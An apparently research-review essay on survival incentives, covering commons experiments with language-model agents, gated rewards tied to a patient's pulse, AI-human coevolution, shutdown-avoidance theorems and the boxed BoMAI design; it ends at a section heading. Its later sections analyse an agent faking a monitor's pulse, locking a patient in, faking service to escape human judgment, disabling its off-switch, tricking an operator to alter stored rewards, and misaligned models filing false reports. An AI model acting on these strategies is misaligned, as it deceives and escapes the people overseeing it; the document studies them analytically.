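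*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a setting without most of these simplifications. Each model ran the finances of a simulated company for up to 132 months. If cash fell below zero, the run ended with a score of zero. Each month the model could close the books, request funding or do nothing. Only closing the books gave an accurate picture of the company's finances, but it used up a month in which the model could have raised money. Funding took one to six months to arrive, and a successful request brought in 70% to 100% of the amount requested. Loans were easier to get than equity, but their interest payments made later months harder to survive.

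Across eleven models, only 16% of runs lasted the full 132 months, and a model with 9 billion parameters did much better than one with 397 billion. With so many months ahead and a score of zero for failure, a perfect planner would have had a strong reason to protect its cash. The low survival rate could come from excessive risk-taking, or equally from models that tried to be careful but requested money too late.

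## Harvesting a resource that can die out

Harvesters deplete a stock of fish whenever they earn, because each ton they land comes out of the stock that supplies the next catch. This differs from a company's cash, which shrinks only when the company spends or loses money. The fish stock grows back as long as some of it is left.

Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish and starts full. Each month a single harvester takes as much as it likes, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. An empty lake stays empty. The harvester earns a reward of 1 for every ton and can fish for a year.

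| Plan | Total catch in 12 months |
|---|---|
| Empty the lake in the first month | 100 |
| Take 50 tons every month | 600 |
| Take 50 tons for 11 months, then everything | 650 |

The harvester can take at most 50 tons from a full lake and still have a full lake the next month. If it takes 60 in the first month, the remaining 40 grow only to 80, and it can then take only 30 if it wants the lake to fill up again. Taking the extra 10 tons therefore reduces the next month's catch by 20. Taking less than 50 doesn't increase later catches, because the fish left over cannot grow past 100 tons. In the last month the harvester takes everything, just as the orchard's agent strips the tree on the last day of its lease.

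Without a deadline, the choice depends on the discount factor. As long as fewer than 50 tons remain, leaving one more ton in the lake adds two tons next month, which are worth $2\gamma$ tons now. The harvester should leave 50 tons if $\gamma$ is above 0.5, and otherwise empty the lake. The threshold is the same as for stripping the tree with $h = 2$, because emptying the lake brings in twice the monthly catch. At $\gamma = 0.9$, taking 50 tons a month forever is worth 500 and emptying the lake is worth 100.

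### When extinction pays

Fish that double every month recover unusually quickly from harvesting. In *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species*, Colin Clark (1973) showed that even the sole owner of a species makes the most money by wiping it out if the owner can still profit from the last animals and the discount rate is sufficiently higher than the population's maximum growth rate.

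A discount rate of 10% a year corresponds to $\gamma = 1/1.1$, or about 0.91. Suppose a whale population can grow by at most 5% a year. An owner who kills a whale and invests the money at 10% will have more next year than one who leaves the whale to breed, and the same is true for every other whale. This holds even for an owner with no competitors, who would receive all the future income from the species, because at that discount rate the future income is worth less than the money from killing the whales now.

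Rare animals are hard to find, so the last ones are expensive to catch. If the last hundred whales cost more to hunt than they sell for, the owner will leave them alone. Even when hunting them is profitable, each live whale makes the others nearby cheaper to find, so the discount rate has to exceed the growth rate by some margin before the owner does better by killing them all.

Impatience also thins a stock long before it destroys it. In the standard logistic model, growth slows as the stock approaches the capacity $K$, so that a remaining stock $S$ grows to $S + gS(1 - S/K)$, where $g$ is the growth rate of a very small stock. Leaving one more ton then adds $1 + g(1 - 2S/K)$ tons to the next stock. With no cost of catching, the harvester should leave the stock at which

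$$\gamma\,\Bigl[1 + g\Bigl(1 - \frac{2S}{K}\Bigr)\Bigr] = 1$$

For a capacity of 100 tons and $g = 0.3$, this gives the following stocks.

| Discount factor | Stock left after each harvest | Catch per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 48 tons | 7.5 tons |
| 0.9 | 31 tons | 6.5 tons |
| 0.8 | 8 tons | 2.3 tons |
| Below 0.77 | none | none after the first harvest |

A harvester with a discount factor of 0.8 has only a slight reason to keep the species alive. The calculation also doesn't account for bad seasons, and one could wipe out a stock of 8 tons.

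### Predators that learned to wait

Learning agents can discover this kind of restraint without being told about it. Ritz, Hohnstein and colleagues (2020) trained a single simulated predator among prey that could reproduce. When the predator could not starve, it learned to keep a herd alive. Ritz, Ratke and colleagues (2021), in *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with a newer training method, then added more predators and the risk of starvation.

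The predators swim in a two-dimensional world for 3,000 steps and get a reward of 10 for each catch, shared with any other predators nearby. They get no reward for sparing prey. A prey animal can reproduce only if it sees no predator and enough time has passed since it last reproduced. In tests that started with one or two prey, the newly trained predator kept a breeding herd and caught the most prey in all but one case. A scripted predator that always chased the nearest prey soon ran out of prey.

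This restraint is surprising under the lake's rule. The predator's discount factor was 0.99 per step, and prey needed at least 100 steps before they could reproduce. A reward 100 steps away counts for only 37% of its value, so two prey then are worth about 0.73 of one prey now. A predator that could catch its prey instantly should have eaten the last one. But chases take time, and Ritz and colleagues note that prey escape more easily when there are few others in their way, so live prey have some extra value. Training may also have ended with a policy that did not quite maximize the discounted sum.

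With two predators, learning went through three stages. At first they hunted so badly that the prey population stayed at its limit. They then became good enough to wipe out the prey, and finally learned to keep a small herd, of about two prey in a demonstration where the limit was six. Ritz and colleagues counted an episode as successful herding if between one and ten prey survived in a world with room for eleven, but unskilled predators could pass this test by luck. The change in the predators' movements is better evidence, since they nearly always moved at full speed early in training and later alternated between moving fast and waiting.

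The threat of starvation did not reliably make the predators more careful. When they started with few prey and little time to live, they did no herding, because they would die before they could benefit from the herd's recovery. Starvation could also prevent learning. Among the slowest predators with the smallest zone for sharing a catch, 96% of episodes failed when the predators could survive only 500 steps without food, compared with 6% at 1,500 steps. Most predators with the 500-step limit died before they learned to catch anything. The four-legged robot similarly learned nothing when any violation ended its reward.

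*Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (Barfuss and Mann, 2021) studied a learner harvesting from a lake where collapse was less severe. At each step the learner could harvest nothing, 20% less than the stock's maximum regrowth, or 20% more. While the stock was at the bottom, the learner received only 10% of the usual reward for its harvest. The stock could still recover from there, so collapse was not a terminal condition.

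The best policy in this model depends on the discount factor, which Barfuss and Mann set at 0.9. On their smallest lake, a fully patient policy would have earned 25% more per step than the learner did. On three slightly larger lakes, the difference was between 1% and 2.4%. They also tried learners that could not tell neighbouring stock levels apart. Most of these earned less than the learner that could distinguish every level, but a few earned about 1% more, because confusing the levels made them act as if they were more patient. The fastest learners all treated an almost empty lake as an empty one.

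### One ton among five harvesters

If five harvesters share the lake, a ton left in the water still becomes two, so as a group they should still leave 50 tons whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. But a harvester that gives up a ton and expects to split the resulting two tons equally with the others will get back only 0.4 of a ton, so it loses more than half a ton whatever its discount factor. Even with two harvesters, each gets back one ton a month later for every ton it gives up, which is a loss if it discounts at all.

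Economists call a stock that many users can draw on a common-pool resource, and its ruin by users who each follow their own interest the tragedy of the commons. The calculation depends, however, on what the other harvesters do with the fish that one of them spares. Suppose the other four take 10 tons each every month, however many fish there are. The fifth harvester can then take 10 tons a month forever, which is worth $10/(1-\gamma)$, or take the remaining 60 tons now and end the fishery. Restraint is better if $\gamma$ exceeds 5/6. With $N$ harvesters who each take an equal share of the 50 tons, the condition is

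$$\gamma > \frac{N}{N+1}$$

This is 0.5 for a sole harvester, 0.83 for five and 0.995 for two hundred. Sharing weakens the incentive to keep the resource alive, but a patient harvester still has that incentive if it can rely on the others.

If a harvester expects the others to empty the lake this month, its restraint saves nothing and it should take as much as it can. Restraint by everyone and immediate collapse are therefore both Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no harvester can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

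A known deadline rules out the good outcome. In the last month, all five harvesters try to take everything and get 20 tons each. In the month before, if the others take 10 tons each, a harvester can take 10 now and 20 later, or take 60 now, which is more. Since all five can work this out, none can count on fish being left for the last month, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Five selfish harvesters who reason perfectly would empty the lake in the first month of the year, whereas a sole harvester would wait until the last.

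### Apples that need neighbours

Researchers first studied this problem with deep reinforcement learning in gridworlds. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game that later work calls Harvest. Agents collect apples, which regrow faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. If the agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there again until the game restarts, which happens every 1,000 steps. Each agent learns independently, and its reward comes from the apples it collects.

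An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. In groups, training went through three phases:

- **Naivety.** For the first 900 episodes or so, the agents wandered about and picked apples when they came across them. The apples stayed plentiful.
- **Tragedy.** The agents became good at finding apples and stripped the map halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random.
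- **Maturity.** From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

The recovery came from agents learning to keep rivals away from the apples, not from learning to take less. They did this by firing a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. With fewer agents harvesting at once, the apples had time to regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, the learned policies were much less sustainable.

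Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures that later studies adapted. Efficiency is the total reward, and equality measures how evenly the agents share it. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, so it falls if they take everything early. Peace falls as agents spend more time removed from the game by the beam. In the mature phase, peace declined while efficiency and sustainability rose.

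In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It took over a territory, harvested there sustainably and collected more than the others. Because it shut them out, it was in effect the territory's sole owner and could keep the benefit of every apple it spared.

HarvestPatch is a version of the game in which the apples grow in separate patches. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) call the last apple in a patch "endangered", because once someone eats that apple, the patch is dead for the rest of the game. An agent that eats the apple is certain to get a reward of 1. If the agent leaves it, the patch regrows only if the other four players leave it too.

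McKee and colleagues rewarded each agent for apples but also penalized it when the split between itself and the others differed from a target split. Groups of purely selfish agents collected 588 on average, and groups whose target was equal shares collected 666. Groups whose target was for everything to go to the others collected 1,553, although a few agents ended up with most of it. Like the coupled agents in the food-sharing experiments, these agents were rewarded for others' success, so their restraint doesn't show how much incentive the ending alone provides.

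### Language models at the lake

The five-harvester lake comes from GovSim, a set of simulations that Piatti, Jin and colleagues built to test language models (*Cooperate or Collapse*, 2024). Each month, five copies of a model privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone took and then talk. If fewer than 5 tons of fish remain, the lake collapses and nobody catches anything again. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

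The models in GovSim are only prompted with the rules, not trained on the size of their catch. Their behaviour shows how a model responds to an incentive described in words, which is a weaker test of the theory than training an agent to maximise the reward.

With seven of the thirteen 2024 models in the main comparison, the resource lasted no more than about a month on average, and each agent ended up with 20 units, its one-fifth share of the initial stock. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for the full year in 53% of runs. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit, that rate fell to 33%. Agents that could talk to each other overused the resource 21% less than agents that couldn't.

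Stocks also survived significantly longer when Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt. The sentence applies universalization, an idea from moral psychology that means asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In the wording given in the replication by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), it states the sustainable amount and warns that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more. The improvement could come from giving the agents the limit or from directing their attention from their own catch to the group's.

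*Theory of Scene*, a 2026 prompting method, leaves the arithmetic to the model. In its worked example, each agent first decides whether the others share its role and whether they compete for the same resource. All five conclude that they do, and each independently asks for 10 tons from the full lake.

### Learning as if everyone chose alike

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) turns universalization into a learning rule for agents that train on reward. It rebuilds the GovSim fishery as a small Markov model in which a collapsed lake is an absorbing state with zero reward. Each month, every agent requests one of eight amounts between 0 and 50 tons, and its reward is the catch it gets.

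An ordinary Q-learner estimates the value of each of its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. A Kant-Q agent updates its estimates only in months when all the agents happen to choose the same amount. In the data it learns from, choosing 10 tons always means that all five agents take 10 tons. It therefore learns the values a sole harvester would learn, and each ton it spares returns two tons to it instead of 0.4.

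This creates a practical difficulty because agents that explore separately rarely choose the same amount. If five agents each choose at random half the time, they will all try a given amount that none of them currently prefers only about once in a million visits. Bharadwaj and colleagues solved this by giving the agents a common random seed, so that their random choices matched. They also tested a team version of Q-learning, in which each agent's reward was the average catch.

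| Five agents, after training | Months the lake lasted | Catch per agent | Equality (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Team reward, half of choices random | 12 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Team reward, a tenth of choices random | 12 | 113 | 0.70 |
| Kant-Q, exploring separately | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 |
| Kant-Q, exploring in step | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |

The discount factor was 0.9, above the threshold of 5/6, so a harvester with restrained partners would have done best to restrain itself. The ordinary learners never had such partners, because half of their choices during training were random, and those random requests averaged about 21 tons. Even if the other four had learned to request 10 tons whenever they weren't exploring, together they would have requested an average of 62.5 tons from a full lake, more than it can replace. A single agent had little control over when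 the lake collapsed, so it had little reason to learn restraint.

The same arithmetic probably explains why the team learners who explored most caught almost nothing. During training, their random requests already exceeded what the lake could sustain, so each agent could best help the team by requesting no fish. When exploration stopped, they all kept requesting almost none.

With 200 agents, Kant-Q with a shared seed still gave every agent 120 tons, while the lake collapsed in the first month under the team learners that explored less. The method needs agents that are in the same position and all follow the rule, as copies of one system might. It fails if one agent always overfishes, because the Kant-Q agents then get no matching months from which to learn about restraint, and they cannot detect or punish that agent.

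### Larger groups and scarcer resources

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, measured how group size affects prompted models. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write a strategy, under either a selfish or a collective instruction, and then turn it into code. In each of the 20 rounds of their resource game, an agent takes either its sustainable share of the stock or twice that share. If every agent takes double in the same round, the stock is gone for good.

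An agent that takes a double share lowers the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four but by less than 1% in a group of 64, while its own gain is the same doubled share. Willis and colleagues simulated users who copied the models and instructions of more successful users. In groups of four, the agents' total earnings ended up 91% of the way from the worst possible total to the best. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and the figure fell to 15%. Instructions alone were not always enough for the large groups to do well. When all 64 of Gemini's strategies had the collective instruction, they reached only about 50%.

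Dilution cannot explain every collapse. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model manage households that produce their own electricity by day and can draw on a shared reserve at night. The prompt tells each copy to keep its own supply going. The agents cannot communicate and are not told to preserve the reserve, but they can cut their demand.

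GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum regrowth. When demand was 10% or 20% above that level, all three drained the reserve. In the 20% case, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7, which left the agents with a worse supply for the rest of the run.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also computed what optimal users would do. At a discount factor of 0.95, the reserve survived even if each user cared only about its own supply. Similarly, four selfish harvesters can sustain restraint in the lake if $\gamma$ is above 0.8. The models behaved like optimal users who put less weight on the future. But a model that misjudged how fast the reserve was shrinking could have produced the same path, so the resemblance doesn't show how the models reasoned.

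### Restraining the others

A harvester can protect a stock by stopping others from taking too much, as the agents with beams did. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let language models report each other for breaking rules in three settings: a fishery adapted from GovSim, a social media market and a competition between chatbots. Some of the models had been trained on bad advice or insecure code, which tends to make a model misbehave in other ways too. None had been trained on the fishery.

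In the market and the chatbot competition, these misaligned models often filed false reports to get rid of competitors. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate. Removing any competitor helps an agent win customers, but only removing an overfisher protects the stock, so honest reporting was in their interest. Models prompted to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishery as well.

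In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five prompted copies of a model share a lake for 12 rounds. Each agent needs 7 tons of fish a round or it starves. After each harvest, the agents can propose rules as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B, on three lakes. All three lakes can hold 100 tons at first, but the capacity of two then shrinks.

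| Lake | Final sustainable catch per round | Five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Strained | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Infeasible | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

A run succeeded if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. The gain on the standard lake is suggestive, but it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Results also varied widely between models. Without laws, GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five of its runs on the standard lake, while Claude Haiku 4.5 emptied it within about three rounds. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, and the lake lasted all 12 rounds every time, but on average fewer than two of the five agents survived because the others caught too little to live on.

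The infeasible lake can support exactly four of the group's five agents. Each of two changes raised success there from 2.5% to 27.5%. The first let the models reason at length before they proposed and voted, and all eleven successful runs involved expelling members. The second started the group with 100 units of savings, which more than covered a shortfall of 7 tons a round for at most nine rounds. All five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs with savings. A dictator who could pass laws without a vote raised success only to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance.

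Across the three lakes, 17% of the agents' proposals were laws that would immediately expel a named member, but only 1.6% of those laws passed. Rehm then took one such law and varied what the voters saw. It won 8% of votes when the ballot named a member to be expelled immediately, and 55% when it named nobody and the expulsion would happen in a later round. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it.

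Delaying the first expulsion may have made starvation more likely. In all seven runs where it came in the first three rounds, the remaining agents all reached the end without starving. The same was true in one of the six runs where it came in round 6 or later. The groups that acted early may have been in better shape to begin with, but even a smaller group needs enough fish left in the lake to breed.

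## What such an incentive protects, and its bearing on shutdown and human survival

A sole harvester leaves 50 tons of fish in the lake because that is enough to refill it. It would leave the same amount if the fish were crowded or diseased, as long as they bred at the same rate. A gated reward works the same way. The agent has a reason to keep the indicator at 1 by the easiest means that works, and only while its reward depends on that indicator. The designer usually cares about something that tends to be correlated with the indicator, such as a person's welfare, but the agent has no reason to maintain that correlation.

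### A reward that stops when a patient dies

Suppose an agent does bookkeeping and earns 1 per step while a wrist monitor reports a patient's pulse. When the signal stops, the reward stops for good. The agent can treat the patient in several ways, some of which take time from its work. With invented but plausible numbers and $\gamma = 0.99$, its choices look like this:

| What the agent does | Reward given up per step | Chance per step that the signal stops | Value to the agent |
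|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the patient | 0 | 1% | 50.3 |
| Provides food and medicine | 0.05 | 0.2% | 79.3 |
| Also provides company and outings | 0.20 | 0.3% | 61.7 |
| Provides food and medicine behind a locked door | 0.06 | 0.1% | 85.5 |
| Plays the monitor a recorded pulse | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The gate gives the agent a reason to feed the patient. But the agent gets less reward from good care than from minimal care, because company takes time and outings add some risk. Locking the patient in increases the reward further, since it prevents accidents. The agent would let the patient out only if outings lengthened the patient's life enough to outweigh their drawbacks, or if the designer made freedom part of the condition.

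The recorded pulse is worth 14.5 more than the locked door, so the agent would accept a one-time loss of up to 14.5 in reward to set up the recorded pulse. Once it is in place, the patient's death no longer affects the reward, so $V - W$ in the earlier inequality is zero and the agent has no reason to keep providing food.

Another source of reward can break the tie even if nobody can tamper with the monitor. Suppose the agent could earn $w$ per step elsewhere, forever, after the patient's death. It would then give up at most about $0.40 \times (1-w)$ per step for food and medicine rather than ignore the patient. With no other work, this limit is 0.40, far above the 0.05 that food and medicine actually require. If $w$ is above about 0.87, the agent stops buying food. If $w$ is above 1, it would give up some reward to make the patient die sooner.

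How much the agent would do to protect people also depends on the wording of the condition. Suppose the agent earns reward as long as at least one human is alive, and it maintains two separate shelters, each with a 1% chance of failing in any step. It can repopulate a failed shelter from the other one unless both fail in the same step, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its future reward is worth at most 100, so it would give up at most about 0.01 of reward per step to remove the remaining risk. That is also the most it would give up for the safety of everyone outside the shelters.

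A designer can add indicators for health, freedom and the number of people alive. This closes some gaps, but the agent will satisfy each new indicator with the least effort too, and each new sensor gives it another reading to falsify.

There is still a case for such a tie. An agent that is indifferent to people would otherwise give up nothing to keep the patient alive. The tie makes the patient's death a large loss to the agent, and the loss grows with the value of the agent's work. The designer needs only a working test of whether someone is alive, not a theory of human welfare. People who survive under bad conditions may also be able to correct the design later, which nobody can do after an extinction.

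However, the tie also gives the agent a reason to control the people it depends on, including when they want to take risks or refuse treatment. Anyone who can threaten the patient can also put pressure on the agent. The tie guards somewhat against killing, but it is a poor instruction to care for people, because most of what makes their lives good has little effect on whether they are likely to have a pulse at the next step.

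### When AI systems need people to repair them

A tie between AI systems and human survival may be harder to cheat if the systems need people for physical work, such as repairing a data centre, than if they only need a monitor to detect a pulse, which could be a recording. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because machines would depend on people for their existence. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns this conjecture into a mathematical model.

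The model follows lineages of AI systems, such as the copies of one AI model. In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), an aligned copy spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on a service to people, while a self-directed copy spends everything on replicating itself. With probability $p$, a shock such as a failure of shared hardware hits the whole lineage. People then restore an aligned copy with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$. Each restoration adds $h_H$ copies to the next generation, and the lineage's own repairs add $h_A$ for every copy.

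In this model, lineages that grow faster become more common, without anyone maximising a reward. In the long run, the lineage with the highest expected logarithm of growth wins. Like Yoshida's logarithmic reward for survival, this criterion heavily penalises coming close to extinction. A lineage can therefore gain from insurance against shocks even if the insurance slows its growth in normal times, and serving people is a form of insurance.

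If restoration is the only thing people offer, and $s$ is above 1/2, the share of aligned copies that selection favours is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} \;-\; (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1} \;-\; (1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

with results below 0 counting as 0 and results above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is the help that reaches self-directed copies by mistake, and the third is the lineage's ability to repair itself. For a 2% chance of a shock and a service that costs 10% of resources, the formula gives these shares:

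| How often people restore the right copies ($s$) | Own repair relative to human repair ($h_A/h_H$) | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0 |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

Two thresholds follow from the formula:

- If $h_A/h_H$ reaches $\frac{p}{(1-p)c}$, about 0.20 here, selection favours no service to people, however accurately they direct their help.
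- If $s$ is no higher than $\frac{(1-p)c+p}{(1-p)c+2p}$, about 85.5% here, selection favours no service even from a lineage that cannot repair itself at all.

Each limit also tightens the other. At an accuracy of 95%, the gain from serving people disappears once a lineage's own repair capacity reaches 0.13 of the human capacity. When people help all copies equally, a lineage that serves them bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with its competitors, so needing people is not enough to make serving them worthwhile. The harvester who spared a ton of fish for four others had the same problem.

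Lo and Zhao describe several ways a lineage can cross these limits. It can invest in its own repairs. Once a unit of resources spent this way yields more than $(2s-1)h_H/c$ units of repair, selection eliminates the service entirely instead of keeping a mixture. If people have a fixed capacity for repairs, a lineage can also cross the limits by growing, because each copy then gets less human help while its own repair capacity stays the same. People can also become less accurate at identifying which copies have been helpful, because checking takes effort, and if everyone benefits equally from the result, those who check gradually lose out to those who don't.

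### How much service is enough for people to survive

Some service to people may not be enough to keep them alive. In the model, aligned copies raise human population growth and self-directed copies lower it, and these effects strengthen as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If people need an aligned share of at least 10% to keep growing, the limit on $h_A/h_H$ with perfect accuracy falls from 0.20 to 0.10. When the ratio is between 0.10 and 0.20, selection still favours some service, but the human population eventually declines to zero if AI systems can outgrow people without human help.

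Lo and Zhao prove that the human population cannot decline to zero if AI systems cannot repair themselves at all, human repair capacity shrinks along with the population, and the effect of AI on human growth has an upper limit. With fewer people to make repairs, shocks do more damage to the AI population, and a smaller AI population does less harm. In one simulation of this full dependence, only 20% of copies were aligned, when people needed 32%. Many people died before the AI population collapsed and the human population recovered.

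If the AIs had some capacity for self-repair, the result could depend on luck. In another simulation, early shocks slowed the AI population's growth long enough for people to become numerous and their help valuable. With fewer early shocks, people died out. In 52% of 1,000 random sequences from the same starting point, the aligned share rose above the required level within ten human generations.

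People could also try to enforce the tie by restricting copies that they judge to be self-directed. But they can misjudge copies, which brings back the problem of the recorded pulse. In an example from Lo and Zhao, people misjudge 10% of the copies that don't fake service, and any copy judged to be self-directed loses a fraction of its successors. Real service reduces growth by 10%, convincingly faked service by 15%, and escape from human control by 20%. Copies that provide real service grow fastest only if the fraction lost is between about 12% and 56%. If it is smaller, openly self-directed copies grow faster. If it is larger, copies that fake service do, because they are never penalized, while some of the real helpers are.

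Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the quantities involved are hard to estimate. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that copies of one lineage choose independently. If they all made the same choice at once, a lineage could not spread its risk. In that case, with the table's settings and no self-repair, service would win only if people restored aligned copies at least 175 times as often as self-directed ones.

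### When the condition is the agent's own operation

An agent's reward may also depend on its own continued operation. Suppose it earns 1 per step and there is a 1% chance each step that someone switches it off for good. Its value is 50.3 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If it could permanently disable the switch, its value would be 100, so it would accept a one-time loss of up to 49.7 in reward to do so. If its rewards were negative, it would press the switch itself, which is the basis of the tripwire proposal.

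This calculation uses one known reward function. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) instead keep the environment fixed and ask how many of the possible reward functions would make it best to avoid shutdown.

Their main results about shutdown concern an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the states it ends up in matter. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. They define "most" reward functions using orbits. An orbit is the set of all reward functions you can get by taking one reward function and reassigning its numbers to the states. A statement holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members support it as oppose it.

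The proof works by swapping rewards:

1. Take a reward function that makes shutdown the best place to end up.
2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other state in which the agent could stay forever.
3. Under the new reward function, staying in that other state is better than shutdown.

Different starting functions lead to different results, so every reward function that favours shutdown has at least one partner of its own that favours staying on. Ignoring ties, at least half of each orbit therefore favours staying on.

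In the researchers' toy example, the agent can shut down, go left to a room with one state in which it can stay, or go right to a room with two. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of those three states turns a reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses this to prove that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit, meaning the set of reward functions made by rearranging the same rewards among the states. It suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, which has many more possible endings, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

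Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best result it can achieve from that state, averaged over many reward functions. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent in the shutdown state can expect 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in can expect the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. Avoiding shutdown is power-seeking in this sense, even if the agent never acquires any resources.

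### Counting goals and having one

The theorem is based on the number of options an environment offers, whereas the incentive to water the fruit tree came from one particular reward function. The terminal state can also have any reward in the theorem, while a dead tree in the orchard always gives zero.

How often shutdown is the best choice can depend heavily on how rewards are assigned. Suppose an agent can end up shut down or in one of three other states. If all four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous range, shutdown is best a quarter of the time. If shutdown always gives zero and each of the other rewards is independently as likely to be positive as negative, shutdown is best only when all three are negative, which happens one time in eight. With shutdown still at zero, it is never best if the other rewards are always positive, and always best if they are always negative.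 The three quarters of cases in the first example where shutdown is not best are a share of a collection of reward functions. That share is not the probability that a system somebody has designed will resist shutdown, because designers do not assign rewards at random.

Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown is also far from showing that it would harm people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the original paper moves from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources without extended argument. Turner and colleagues do label that step a conjecture, and write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. Conversely, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) argues that a system that does not resist shutdown would probably do only limited damage, because people would stop it as soon as they noticed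 a problem. This argument depends on people noticing the problem in time.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

The theorems describe optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, but training rarely produces an optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. In their simplest example, Pac-Man can die now, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Dying is best in two of them, and surviving is best in the other four.

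The same kind of counting works for procedures that don't maximise anything. One example is a procedure that takes a setting from 1 to 6 and chooses death only at 1, so it survives at the other five. The result does not apply to a procedure that chooses death at every setting, because that procedure is not retargetable. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the argument to trained agents on the grounds that training can more easily be retargeted towards actions that keep options open, such as avoiding shutdown.

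These results don't show which settings real training uses. Developers may train a system specifically to accept shutdown, and whether that works is an empirical question that counting can't settle. A trained system also may not pursue its reward at all. Turner and Tadepalli point out that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will optimise reward in new situations.

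### An agent in a locked room

One response to these incentives is to prevent an agent's actions in the outside world from affecting its reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, design an idealised agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text and types in a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If anyone presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero for every remaining step.

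BoMAI maximises only the reward for the current episode. Its text can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, and by then all the rewards for the episode are fixed, so gaining power outside the room cannot increase the reward it maximises. Unlike the tripwire, this design does not depend on the agent having an incentive to end its own operation.

However, the door also gives the agent a reason to keep the operator in the room and willing to continue, because opening it with 30 steps left can remove up to 30 in reward. This is a small version of the patient behind the locked door. The time limit on each episode restricts how much the agent can gain, and Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent may seek power inside the box.

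They also raise the more serious problem that the operator's rewards end up in the computer's memory. An agent might suppose that the stored number is what counts, and trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes that number. No past experience would contradict this belief if nobody had ever tampered with the memory.

To deal with this, they make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to predict an episode. They prove that, with a strong enough preference, the agent will probably end up planning with a model in which outside events do not affect its rewards. The proof assumes that the dangerous models need more memory than an accurate model of the room. The evidence for this is indirect. Among agents that did well on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory.

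The guarantee holds only eventually, and the full algorithm is far too demanding to run. The design also rewards answers that convince the operator, even if they are wrong. Cohen and colleagues think people could correct such deception by trial and error, for instance by asking the agent in a later episode to argue against its earlier answer.

### Indifference to continuing

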